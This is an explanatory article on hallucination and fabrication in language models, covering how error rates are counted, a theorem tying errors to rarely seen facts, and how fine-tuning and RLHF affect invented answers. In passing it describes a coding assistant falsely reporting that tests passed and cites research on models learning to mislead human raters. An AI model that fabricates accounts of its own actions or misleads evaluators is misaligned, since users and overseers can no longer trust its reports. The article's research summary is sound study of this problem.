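# Fabrication and hallucination in language models after reinforcement learning

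## Terms, training stages and ways of counting

A language model is a program that writes text one small piece at a time, picking each piece by probabilities learned from a very large body of writing. The models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude will answer almost any question fluently, but some of the answers are false. Researchers use the term *hallucination* for a plausible false statement that a model presents as true. A *fabrication* is a hallucination that invents a specific item, such as a date, a book, or a step the model never carried out.

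*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) reports how three chatbots answered on 11 November 2025 when asked what PGGB stands for. GPT-5 said the letters have several meanings and gave "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund", which has no word beginning with B, and added that the fund trades on the New York Stock Exchange. DeepSeek, in its reasoning mode, answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". "Production Guild of Great Britain" would have been correct, and so would *abstention*, which means declining to answer or saying that one does not know.

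All three models had gone through extensive training that rewards good answers but not bad ones. Such training has helped to reduce errors like invented abbreviations, and Kalai and colleagues write that hallucination rates have fallen substantially since the early models. But the errors persist in the best systems, sometimes even when the prompt invites the model to abstain. *Why language models hallucinate*, the preprint that preceded the *Nature* paper, describes a prompt that asked a leading open-source model for Kalai's birthday, but only if it knew the date. On three separate attempts the model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, although his birthday is in autumn.

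If a model gives three different dates in three attempts at the same question, that suggests it is guessing, and researchers can measure this inconsistency. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) asked a model the same question 100 times and compared the frequency of its most common answer with that answer's accuracy. The agreement between the two is one form of *calibration*, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. They also asked models to state their confidence as a percentage. A well-calibrated model is right 75% of the time when it states 75% confidence. The models they tested consistently overstated their confidence.

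The way to detect a fabrication depends on what the model invented. To detect a false fact, such as a wrong birthday, a reader needs an independent source for the correct one. An invented reference is often easier to detect, because a library catalogue or court database will usually show whether the work or case exists. It is harder to detect a real case cited for something the court never held. Invented actions became a concern once models began to use tools. For example, a coding assistant may report that it ran the tests and they passed when it ran nothing, which a reader can check in the session log.

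The setting also matters, and rates from recall tests should not be compared directly with rates from tests based on documents. In a recall test, the model gets only a question and has to answer from what it learned in training. In the other common setting, it gets a document and has to stay within it. A summary that adds a true fact missing from the document then usually counts as an error, while one that repeats the document's own mistake does not. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs a legal benchmark of this second kind, with 120 tasks from 24 areas of practice. Its graders check every finished piece of work against the source documents, and one material hallucination cancels all credit for the task, even if the work meets every other criterion.

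### From next-word prediction to reinforcement learning

In *pretraining*, the first stage, the model reads existing text and, at each point, assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The score is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. This is about 0.69 if the model gave that token an even chance and about 4.6 if it gave it one in a hundred. After each batch of text, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to lower the score. The product of the token probabilities is the probability of a whole text, and over many rounds the model's distribution over texts comes to resemble that of the training text.

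This score depends on truth only to the extent that the training text is true. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a sentence that begins "Adam Tauman Kalai was born on". A date usually follows those words, so a pretrained model will supply one whether or not the birthday appeared in its training data. Such guessing is a particular risk with *long-tail facts*, which are facts about things that rarely appear in the training data.

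All training after pretraining is called *post-training*. It usually begins with fine-tuning on examples. People, or another model, write good responses to a set of prompts, and the model trains on those responses with the same next-token score as in pretraining. This mostly changes the model's habits, so that it answers a request instead of continuing the text. The score doesn't distinguish between examples whose facts the model already had and examples whose facts are new to it.

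In reinforcement learning, the model instead writes its own answers, and the training scores them. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, the model first produces two or more answers to the same prompt, and people mark the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns from many of these comparisons to give each answer a score. Developers commonly fit it so that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B equals 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the scores of the two answers. If the scores are equal, the chance is 50%, and if A leads by two points, it is about 88%. The language model then writes new answers, and the reward model gives each whole answer a score that predicts human approval. The training makes high-scoring answers more probable, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.

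*Reasoning-focused reinforcement learning* uses a check in place of the forecast. The model writes a long chain of reasoning and a final answer, and a program tests the answer, for instance by comparing it with a known result or running the code it contains. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025), the safety document for two such models, states that the models learn through this training to refine their thinking, try different strategies and recognise their mistakes. Each sampled attempt, including both the reasoning and the answer, is called a *rollout*.

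A widely used method for turning checks into parameter changes is *group relative policy optimization*, or GRPO, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. The model produces a group of rollouts for the same question, and each gets an "advantage":

A = (r − m) / s

Here r is the reward of the rollout, m is the mean reward of its group and s is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose the model produces eight rollouts for a question, and the check gives one point for a correct answer and zero for anything else, which is called *accuracy-only grading*. If two rollouts are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct rollout has an advantage of +1.73 and each of the other six has −0.58. Training then raises the probability of the tokens in the two correct rollouts and lowers the probability of the tokens in the rest, within limits that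 keep any single update small. If six of the eight were correct, the advantages would be +0.58 and −1.73, because the advantage is always larger in size for the rarer outcome. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, and the model learns nothing from the group.

In the basic version of the method, one number applies to the entire rollout, so the reasoning is rewarded or penalized along with the answer. An "I don't know" among the six unsuccessful attempts receives the same −0.58 as an invented name.

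The sequence above is simplified. Developers repeat stages, mix several kinds of reward in a single run and seldom publish full details of their training, so comparing two released models rarely isolates the effect of one stage.

### One set of answers, three rates

The *hallucination rate* is the share of cases with a false answer, but published rates differ in which cases they include. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right, gets 10 wrong and declines 40. Its hallucination rate is 10% of all questions, 16.7% of the 60 it attempted, or 20% of the 50 it did not answer correctly.

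The choice can reverse a ranking. The three imaginary models below all give exactly ten false answers per hundred questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Share of all questions | Share of attempts | Share of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 10 | 40 | 10% | 16.7% | 20% |
| B | 80 | 10 | 10 | 10% | 11.1% | 50% |
| C | 5 | 10 | 85 | 10% | 66.7% | 10.5% |

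Model B answers the most questions correctly. It looks best when the denominator is attempts and worst when the denominator is questions not answered correctly. The reverse is true of Model C, which answers almost no questions correctly and mostly declines to answer. The share of all questions indicates how many false answers a user should expect from a batch of queries, and the share of attempts indicates how far to trust an answer the model gives. The last column shows how often a model invents an answer instead of declining when it doesn't answer correctly. This rate can rise even if a model answers more questions correctly and gives no more false answers than before, because the denominator shrinks.

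Published accounts sometimes mix up these rates. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes a hallucination rate of the last kind as incorrect answers divided by total answers. But the accuracy and hallucination rate it gives for one model add up to well over 100%, which would be impossible under that definition.

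### SimpleQA, PersonQA and AA-Omniscience

Three recall benchmarks supply many of the published figures. SimpleQA, which Wei and colleagues built at OpenAI, has 4,326 short questions, each with a single answer that should not change over time. One asks who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). Two people had to reach the same answer independently for a question to be included, and the team estimates that about 3% of the questions are still faulty. At least one of four responses from OpenAI's models also had to be wrong, so SimpleQA is hard by design, and a model's error rate on it is weak evidence of how often the model errs in ordinary use.

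A grading model marks each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. A response that includes a wrong answer counts as incorrect even if it hedges, as when it names the right footballer but adds that another may have scored too. Wei and colleagues report incorrect answers as a share of all questions and correct answers as a share of attempts, so a reader can work out the share of questions that received each grade. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) later cut the set to 1,000 questions, removing duplicates and wrong labels and evening out the topics.

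PersonQA, also from OpenAI, consists of questions about people that can be answered with publicly available facts. Its denominator has to be inferred. OpenAI describes both PersonQA and SimpleQA as measuring accuracy on attempted answers, but PersonQA accuracy and hallucination rate add up to less than 100% for every model in the card, so they can't both be shares of attempts. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) defines the hallucination rate by whether the model answered the question incorrectly, which suggests a share of all questions. Even so, the two documents give o4-mini nearly the same PersonQA accuracy but hallucination rates more than ten points apart, with no explanation next to the figures.

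*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark from Artificial Analysis with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. An automated system wrote the questions from authoritative sources and filtered them for difficulty. The model has no tools and is told to answer only if confident. Each response is graded as correct, partially correct, incorrect or an abstention. An answer of "25" is partially correct, for example, if the question asked for one decimal place and the reference is 24.8. The hallucination rate is i / (p + i + a), where i counts incorrect answers, p partially correct ones and a abstentions. This is the number of incorrect answers as a share of all questions not answered correctly, as in the last column of the table. A separate index, 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a), where c counts correct answers, would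 give models A, B and C scores of 40, 70 and −5.

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis released version 1.1, which drops questions that had become too easy and calls the index Net Score. The formula for the hallucination rate is unchanged, but the set now has 3,000 questions by Artificial Analysis' count. The change in questions alone lowers the Net Score of most models, so comparisons between the two versions are unreliable.

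Two studies with the same denominator are still not comparable if their prompts differ. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs SimpleQA Verified independently, used to give each model only the question, and one model declined 82% of the questions while another declined 2%. Since August 2026 it has told models that the test is a guessing game with no penalty for wrong answers. Among the models it retested, the average share of questions declined fell from 15% to under 1%. The AA-Omniscience prompt gives models nearly the opposite instruction.

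Graders also differ. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), which uses attempts as the denominator for one of its accuracy figures, adds a grade of "unknown" for when the grading model cannot tell whether an answer matches the reference. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) has a model check claims by web search and counts any claim that is partly true, very vague or unverifiable as true. This reduces false alarms, but an invention too obscure to refute also counts as true. Grading is harder for longer answers, which may contain dozens of claims, and Wei and colleagues leave open whether a model that does well on one-line questions also does well on longer answers.

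## Facts the model has rarely seen

Some false answers repeat false sentences in the training text, such as popular misconceptions. Cleaner text would prevent these errors but not others. Kalai and colleagues prove that a pretrained model should be expected to state falsehoods even if every sentence it learned from is true and the text has plenty of examples of people admitting that they don't know.

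A program that answers "I don't know" to everything makes no errors, and neither does one that only repeats true sentences from its training text. But both do badly at pretraining, where the task is to match the probability of each text, including texts outside the sample. A model that matched those probabilities perfectly would also make no errors, but it would need an impractically large amount of text. Real models have to generalise from a limited sample, and the proof concerns the errors that result.

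### Writing true statements and recognising them

The proof links writing plausible, true statements to judging whether a given statement is valid.

Kalai and colleagues turn the second task into a test. Half of its items are valid texts, which come up as often as they do in the training distribution. The other half are errors, all equally likely. Any language model can take the test, because it assigns a probability to every text. If there are E possible errors, a probability above 1/E counts as the answer "valid" and anything lower counts as "error". The share of items that the model sorts wrongly is its misclassification rate, and the theorem states that

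error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ

The error rate here is the chance that a text the model writes is false, and V is the number of valid texts. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to the texts above the cutoff and the total the training distribution gives to them.

The factor of two comes from the way the test is built. Errors make up half of the test, so each of the E possible errors has a weight of 1/(2E). The model wrongly accepts an error only if it gives that error a probability above 1/E, so it will write the error more than twice as often as the error appears in the test.

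The model can also wrongly reject valid texts by giving each one a probability of at most 1/E, so together they get at most V/E. If δ is zero, the model and the training distribution put the same total probability below the cutoff. Any probability that the rejected valid texts have in the training distribution but not in the model must therefore go to errors below the cutoff.

Both corrections are small if the model is well calibrated and there are many more ways to be wrong than right. In the worst case, the model is no better than chance at telling true statements of a certain kind from false ones. Its misclassification rate is then close to 50%, and nearly everything it writes of that kind will be false.

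Models can therefore be expected to make errors that are hard to recognise. They seldom misspell words, because spelling follows regular patterns, but birthdays have no pattern to learn. Models can also make errors when a pattern exists but they represent it badly. *Why language models hallucinate* gives the example of counting letters, which is hard for a model that reads text in tokens. Asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one.

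### The birthday example

For facts without a pattern, the theorem leads to an estimate based only on the training text. The *singleton rate* is the fraction of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, a pretrained model should give a false date for at least about 20% of all birthday questions, provided the questions follow the same distribution as the training text.

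The model can still get the once-mentioned birthdays right, because the proof allows it to memorise every birthday it has seen. The errors concern people whose birthdays it never saw. The proof uses the birthdays seen only once to estimate how often such people come up, a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If one mention in five was of a person who came up only once, the next mention has about a one in five chance of being of someone new.

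Training can't reveal anything about a birthday that is missing from the text, so the proof in the supplement to Kalai and colleagues' paper treats these dates as random draws made after training. The model can only tell true from false at chance level on such dates, so its misclassification rate there is one half, and doubling that rate gives back the full 20%.

The exact bound, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is

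error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the singleton rate, N is the number of training examples and E is now the number of wrong answers to each question, which is 364 for a birthday. Take s = 0.20 and δ = 0. The second term subtracts about half a percentage point. The third subtracts 11.8 points if there are a million examples, which leaves a guaranteed error rate of only 7.7%. With 100 million examples it subtracts 1.5 points, and the guaranteed rate is 18%.

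A calibrated model can come close to this lower bound. Kalai and colleagues describe one that correctly gives every birthday it has seen. For everyone else, it abstains as often as the training text does and otherwise picks a date at random. Its error rate is at most 364/365 of the singleton rate, plus a term that shrinks as the training set grows. For facts that nearly always appear many times, such as the capitals of countries, the singleton rate is close to zero, so the lower bound doesn't guarantee any errors, and models rarely get these facts wrong.

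Kalai and Vempala proved an earlier version of this result in 2024 that left out prompts and the option to abstain. Kalai and colleagues report that experiments published by Miao and Kearns in 2026 largely confirm the link between hallucination, the singleton rate and calibration.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem is informative only if δ is small. δ compares the model's probabilities with those of the training text, so it concerns a different kind of calibration from the agreement between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. After pretraining, δ should be small. If it were large, multiplying the probabilities of all the texts above the cutoff by a single constant would improve the pretraining score, and training should already have made such an easy improvement. *Why language models hallucinate* reprints OpenAI charts of a related kind of calibration, in which GPT-4 was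 well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

The singleton result also assumes that the facts are arbitrary, meaning that each correct answer is random and can't be guessed from other facts. Few real facts are like this. A person's name often suggests a nationality, for example, and a model that uses such hints will make fewer errors than the bound implies. The other simplifications have the opposite effect. Real training text contains errors, and most facts can be worded in several ways, so Kalai and colleagues expect real error rates to be higher.

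None of this makes hallucination inevitable in a finished product. *Why language models hallucinate* describes a system that never hallucinates because it answers only what it can with a question-and-answer database and a calculator, and otherwise replies "I don't know". It is badly calibrated in the theorem's sense, because it abstains where the training text would supply a date, but users should want it to abstain there, and it could still state its confidence accurately. So the theorem explains why models fabricate at the end of pretraining, and post-training could in principle remove the problem by teaching them to abstain. One reason it hasn't is that most tests give no credit for abstaining.

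Invented references don't fit the singleton account well. Scholars publicise their work, so the same title tends to appear on a personal page, in a CV, on a publication server and in other people's reference lists. The singleton rate for publications should therefore be low, yet invented references are a well-known kind of fabrication. When the team asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's dissertation, each gave a different wrong title and a different wrong year.

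Kalai and colleagues point out that this doesn't contradict the theorem, which sets only a minimum. They suggest, though they don't test it, that the cause could be a poor model, as with counting letters, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

### Early measurements of the long tail

Researchers measured the effect of rarity before anyone proved a theorem about it. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted how many training documents mention both the subject of a trivia question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of questions correctly when there were about ten such documents, and more than 55% when there were ten thousand. The counts are rough, since only about 60% of the 300 documents the team read contained relevant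 information.

Questions about rare things don't seem to be inherently harder, since people who had the background text in front of them did best on the rarest questions. To test whether the number of relevant documents affects a model's accuracy, Kandpal and colleagues picked questions at every level of rarity, deleted all the documents relevant to them, about 30% of the training text, and retrained a model with 4.8 billion parameters. Accuracy fell sharply on the questions that had once had many relevant documents, but hardly changed on those that had few, because the original model had done poorly on them too.

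Larger models did better, but accuracy rose slowly with size. Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated the trend for BLOOM and estimated that a model would need more than 10^18 parameters to match people on rare questions. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) found a similar pattern with PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions ranked by Wikipedia page views. On the 4,000 least popular questions, a model with 6 billion parameters got 15% right and the much larger GPT-3 got 19%. Larger models improved mostly on popular subjects. Some correct answers were guesses, since a name can suggest a nationality and a few common answers cover many questions.

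Search helped most with the facts that models recalled least accurately. On PopQA questions about the least popular subjects, a 2.7-billion-parameter model given one retrieved paragraph beat GPT-3 without retrieval. Kandpal and colleagues found that a model given the right Wikipedia paragraph was most accurate on the rarest facts, the reverse of the usual pattern. Keyword search helped less because it sometimes missed the right paragraph, slightly more often for rare facts. On popular subjects, a misleading paragraph could cause a model to miss a question it had answered correctly without search.

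These two studies measured accuracy, which doesn't separate false answers from abstentions. Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023) did separate them in *Head-to-Tail*. They wrote 18,171 questions and told each model to reply "unsure" if it was not confident. In each category, the "head" consists of the most popular subjects, which together account for a third of the total popularity, measured for instance by votes or page views. The "tail" consists of the least popular subjects, which account for another third. More than 99.9% of films are in the tail.

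| Model and subjects | Right | Wrong | Unsure or empty | Wrong, as a share of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, head | 40.3% | 23.3% | 36.4% | 36.6% |
| GPT-4, tail | 19.0% | 15.9% | 65.1% | 45.6% |
| Llama 2 (70B), head | 16.2% | 30.3% | 53.5% | 65.2% |
| Llama 2 (70B), tail | 6.1% | 38.6% | 55.3% | 86.4% |

GPT-4 gave false answers to a smaller share of questions about obscure subjects than about famous ones, because it abstained much more often on the obscure ones. Llama 2 abstained about equally often on both, and gave more false answers about obscure subjects. When either model did attempt an answer, it was less likely to be correct if the subject was obscure. Sun and colleagues suspect that differences in fine-tuning and reinforcement learning explain why some models abstain when they lack an answer and others invent one.

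### Stored facts that the model fails to recall

When a recent large model gets a rare fact wrong, it has often stored the fact, at least if the fact is in Wikipedia. Early studies generally assumed that the model had never stored it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia articles.

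To test whether a model had stored a fact, the researchers gave it the article's text up to the point where the answer appears and asked it to continue the text or answer a question about the fact. A fact counted as stored if more than half of the model's gradable answers were right on at least one of these two tasks. To count as known, a fact had to pass a harder test without the article text, in which the model had to answer each of four questions correctly more than half the time. Two questions asked for the fact in the article's order (where did Oasis play their first gig?) and two in reverse (which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?).

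The strongest models had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but without written reasoning they failed the harder test on roughly a quarter to a third of them. Rarity affected recall much more than storage. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most visited fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited fifth. It could recall 84.6% of the stored facts from the most visited pages but only 63.3% of those from the least visited.

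Making a model larger mostly helps it store more facts. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that the model neither stored nor knew fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion. As size increased, a growing share of the errors concerned facts the model had stored but couldn't recall.

Written reasoning raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall by 20.1 percentage points for facts from obscure pages and 11.3 points for facts from popular ones, narrowing the gap from about 21 points to 12.5. This is surprising because the questions don't require step-by-step deduction. Calderon and colleagues think that reasoning helps the model retrieve facts it has already stored. In models built for reasoning, it produced the right answer for 40% to 65% of the facts that were stored but not recalled directly, and for at most 20% of those that were not stored.

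Model size and reasoning both make the curve flatter than it was in 2022, but a gap remains. The test draws every fact from Wikipedia, so it leaves out the facts that matter most to the singleton theorem. Even a rarely visited article is much more prominent than a birthday in a single obituary. The results also don't give a hallucination rate, because the scores leave out abstentions. They lend some support to the idea that invented references come from unreliable storage and retrieval, since they show that a model can store a fact and still answer wrongly.

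### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

Fine-tuning can add errors of its own. Example answers written by people can contain facts that the model hasn't learned, and fine-tuning trains the model to produce those answers anyway. A common conjecture is that this teaches the model to guess, giving a confident answer whether or not it has learned the fact.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, studied a version of Google's PaLM 2 that had only been pretrained. They collected 170 answers to each question, using ten different prompts, and labelled a fact unknown if the model never answered correctly. This happened for 36% of the questions. They then fine-tuned the model on sets with different proportions of known and unknown facts.

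The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. If training stopped early, when accuracy on separate questions was at its best, the unknown examples did almost no harm, because the model had absorbed few of them. The damage came later. Gekhman and colleagues found that test accuracy roughly followed a straight line:

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u

Here k and u are the fractions of the whole training set made up of known and unknown examples, respectively, that the model has learned so far. If half of the examples are known and half unknown, the formula gives an accuracy of about 40.6% when the model has learned all the known examples and none of the unknown ones. This falls to 36.4% when it has learned them all.

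In the most extreme case, a model was trained only on unknown facts until it had learned them all. It then correctly answered just 55.8% of the kind of questions that the original model had reliably got right, compared with 98.4% for a model trained for equally long on well-known facts.

This shows that new facts can do harm, but not that they do it by teaching the model to guess. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, compared that explanation with two others: that the model runs out of capacity to store facts, and that new facts interfere with old facts about similar things. They taught models invented facts about places, some with realistic names such as "Bergadena" and others with random codes as names. If the models were learning a general habit of guessing, both kinds should do similar damage. Models that learned facts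 about realistic names forgot real facts, and they forgot more as they learned more names. The random codes caused almost no forgetting, even with a million new facts.

Interference also suggests a remedy. Kaplan and colleagues saved a copy of the model early in fine-tuning and penalised later versions for moving away from the copy's output probabilities. In their main experiment, accuracy on known facts outside the training set dropped by about 15 percentage points with ordinary fine-tuning but by about 2 with the penalty, and the model still learned nearly as many new facts. On a more realistic set of instructions and answers, the penalty reduced the drop from 7.4 points to 1.7.

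These results are strong evidence about one kind of error, the loss of facts the model used to know. Kaplan and colleagues define a hallucination as a wrong answer to a question the model got right before fine-tuning. They didn't measure whether a model invents an answer or abstains when it never knew the fact. Fine-tuning may still teach the model to guess in that situation, even if interference explains the forgetting.

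### Reinforcement learning on trivia questions

In reinforcement learning, a model trains on its own answers, so the reward can favour facts it already has but can't supply new ones. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, used this kind of training to improve recall. They noticed that reasoning models, which train mostly on mathematics and code, don't reason as well as they could about facts. Adding "think step-by-step" to the prompt raised the share of right answers on two sets of factual questions by an average of 0.8 percentage points, but didn't consistently help in mathematics.

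They then trained gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on questions from the trivia dataset TriviaQA. An exact answer scored 1 point, a response that contained the right answer among other words scored 0.5, and anything else scored 0. Responses in the wrong format also received a small penalty. The training used a variant of GRPO with eight rollouts per question.

The model's accuracy on TriviaQA test questions rose from 60.1% to 70.0%, and its accuracy on a set of real Google queries rose from 30.7% to 34.9%. When Ma and Hewitt instead fine-tuned the same starting model on its own successful reasoning, TriviaQA accuracy reached only 63.8%. Fine-tuning on the correct answers without real reasoning produced a model that got about 26% right, compared with 45.2% for the original model with its reasoning switched off.

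It isn't clear what the model learned. Its reasoning became only slightly longer, from 94 tokens to 107 on average, and Ma and Hewitt could see no consistent improvement in its quality. Often the right answer just came up sooner. Asked who wrote *Plain Tales from the Hills*, the original model mentioned Rabindranath Tagore in its reasoning, then answered "Abdul Hamid". The trained model answered Rudyard Kipling at once. Asked which country has the Manuel M. Torres Dam, the trained model went through Venezuela, Vietnam and Colombia before correctly answering Mexico. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) has models answer without reasoning during this kind of training, so any gain should come mainly from better recall.

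On SimpleQA, which has much more obscure questions, the share of right answers rose only from 3.5% to 4.1%, a difference that was not statistically significant. A model of this size probably never stored most of those facts, so better recall couldn't help. It would have been more useful for the model to learn to abstain on such questions, but abstaining earned no reward. Ma and Hewitt report only correct answers, so their figures don't show whether the trained model abstained more or less often on the questions it still couldn't answer.

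## What training on human preferences did to fabrication

Ma and Hewitt could check each trivia answer against a known one. Most questions people ask chatbots have no answer key, so RLHF relies on human judgement. Whether this discourages fabrication depends on how much raters can tell about an answer by reading it.

### How a false answer can earn a high score

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-documented early case, InstructGPT, a family of models that OpenAI built from GPT-3. About 40 contractors wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts for fine-tuning and ranked answers to about 33,000 prompts to train the reward model. The reinforcement learning then used about 31,000 prompts and the proximal policy optimization (PPO) algorithm.

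Factual accuracy affects this process only through the raters' choices. Suppose a user asks for the date of a minor battle. One answer gives an invented date with some convincing detail, and the other is "I don't know." A rater who looks up the date will reject the first answer, and RLHF will then discourage fabrication. A rater with no time to check may prefer it because it looks complete. If raters pick the invented date 70% of the time, a reward model that matches their choices will score it 0.85 points higher, and training will make such answers more likely.

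*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier studies in which people overlooked subtle errors and approved flawed answers that were assertive, long or flattering. The reward model adds its own mistakes. OpenAI's reward models predicted the preferences of raters outside their training data only about 70% of the time. *Proxy objectives in reinforcement learning from human feedback* (Schulman, 2023) described the method as a chain of approximations, any of which can take the result further from what the developers wanted.

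Instructions to raters can change which answers they prefer. OpenAI told its raters to reward humility about uncertain claims, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this taught InstructGPT to hedge too much. For example, when asked, it said nobody could accurately predict what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed. But hedging didn't prevent fabrication. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, the model offered several theories, including one it attributed to "some experts" that eating a sock helps the brain come out of its meditative state.

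### Fewer false answers, worse calibration

OpenAI's raters also checked how often the models invented content in closed-domain tasks, such as summarising a document or answering questions about it. InstructGPT added information that was not in the source in 21% of its answers, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

RLHF can't account for all of InstructGPT's reduction in hallucination, because the model was also fine-tuned on examples. Ouyang and colleagues also chart results for the fine-tuned model without RLHF. In comments on an essay by the computer scientist Yoav Goldberg, one reader pointed out that this model hallucinated less than both GPT-3 and the RLHF models. Another replied that its advantage over the RLHF models was small and held only at the largest size.

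The two stages are easier to separate on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack, that invite popular misconceptions. The table shows results for the largest models, which were first given six sample questions and answers. Automated graders scored the models' answers.

| Model | True and informative | True but uninformative | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 25.1% | 3.3% | 71.6% |
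| After fine-tuning on examples | 27.1% | 24.4% | 48.5% |
| After RLHF (InstructGPT) | 68.9% | 2.3% | 28.8% |

Fine-tuning reduced false answers mostly by replacing them with uninformative ones, such as "I have no comment". RLHF reduced false answers further and made nearly all the true answers informative. But when the researchers kept the six samples and added an instruction to the prompt to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain, InstructGPT gave false answers to 39.0% of the questions, compared with 14.8% for the fine-tuned model. Human graders also found a smaller improvement over GPT-3 than the table shows, and they rated the smallest InstructGPT model slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

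OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) states that the pretrained GPT-4 did only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA but improved greatly after RLHF. The released GPT-4 also scored 19 percentage points higher than GPT-3.5 on OpenAI's internal factual tests, but that comparison includes the effect of better pretraining. On multiple-choice exams, GPT-4 did equally well on average before and after RLHF, which suggests that RLHF changed how the model answered more than it changed the knowledge learned in pretraining.

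GPT-4's calibration got worse after post-training. OpenAI compared the probability the model gave to each answer option with how often that option was correct, using part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The calibration error, or average gap between confidence and accuracy, rose from 0.7 percentage points before post-training to 7.4 afterwards.

This kind of damage may be partly reversible. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) reports that a single adjustment largely repaired the calibration of an earlier RLHF model. The adjustment divides the logarithms of the model's probabilities by 2.5, then rescales the resulting probabilities to add up to one. For a question with two options, it turns 95% confidence into about 76%. The adjustment largely worked without changing the order of the options, so the model's original probabilities still contained useful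 information about which answers were doubtful. The researchers warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways this adjustment can't fix.

### Schulman's hypothesis

John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who worked on InstructGPT, thought that reinforcement learning could teach a model when to admit uncertainty. In a 2023 talk reported by The Decoder, he also argued that fine-tuning a model on facts it hasn't stored teaches it to guess. The person who writes an example answer, such as *Solo* for the title of the Han Solo spin-off film, usually can't tell whether the model has stored that fact.

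Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, explained how reinforcement learning might reduce fabrication. A model's guesses are usually wrong, so if wrong answers score badly, the model should learn over time to rely on what it has stored or to abstain. But training can't reward abstaining if the model never says "I don't know", so Goldberg suggested first fine-tuning the model to use the phrase. He also proposed a high reward for correct answers, a fairly low one for abstaining and a strong penalty for errors.

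Schulman acknowledged that RLHF as OpenAI practised it lacked such a reward. A ranking doesn't show how much better one answer is than another, and a long answer may contain a single error among many true statements. Raters often lack the information to check a claim, so they reward answers that sound right.

Later results support only part of the hypothesis. Gekhman and colleagues confirmed that fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts can do harm, but Kaplan and colleagues traced the loss of known facts to interference rather than a habit of guessing. The InstructGPT results also count against a simple version of the hypothesis, because fine-tuning on human examples reduced false answers on TruthfulQA. Reinforcement learning can correct guessing only if the reward separates true answers from convincing ones, and experiments since 2023 have found that preference rewards often don't.

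### Rewards for stated confidence

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested whether reward models score answers higher for stating high confidence. They took pairs of answers from an existing benchmark for reward models and added a line such as "Confidence: 9" to each answer, using numbers from 7 to 10 for high confidence and 0 to 3 for low. The reward models consistently scored the high-confidence version of an answer above the low-confidence version, even if people had originally rejected that answer. When the worse answer in a pair had high confidence and the better one had low confidence, the reward models scored the worse answer higher much more often than before.

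Models showed the same tendency after preference training. The team compared two fine-tuned models with versions trained further, one with PPO and the other with *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which learns from preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. When asked to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 on common-sense questions, the fine-tuned models gave a wide range of scores, while the versions trained further mostly gave high ones.

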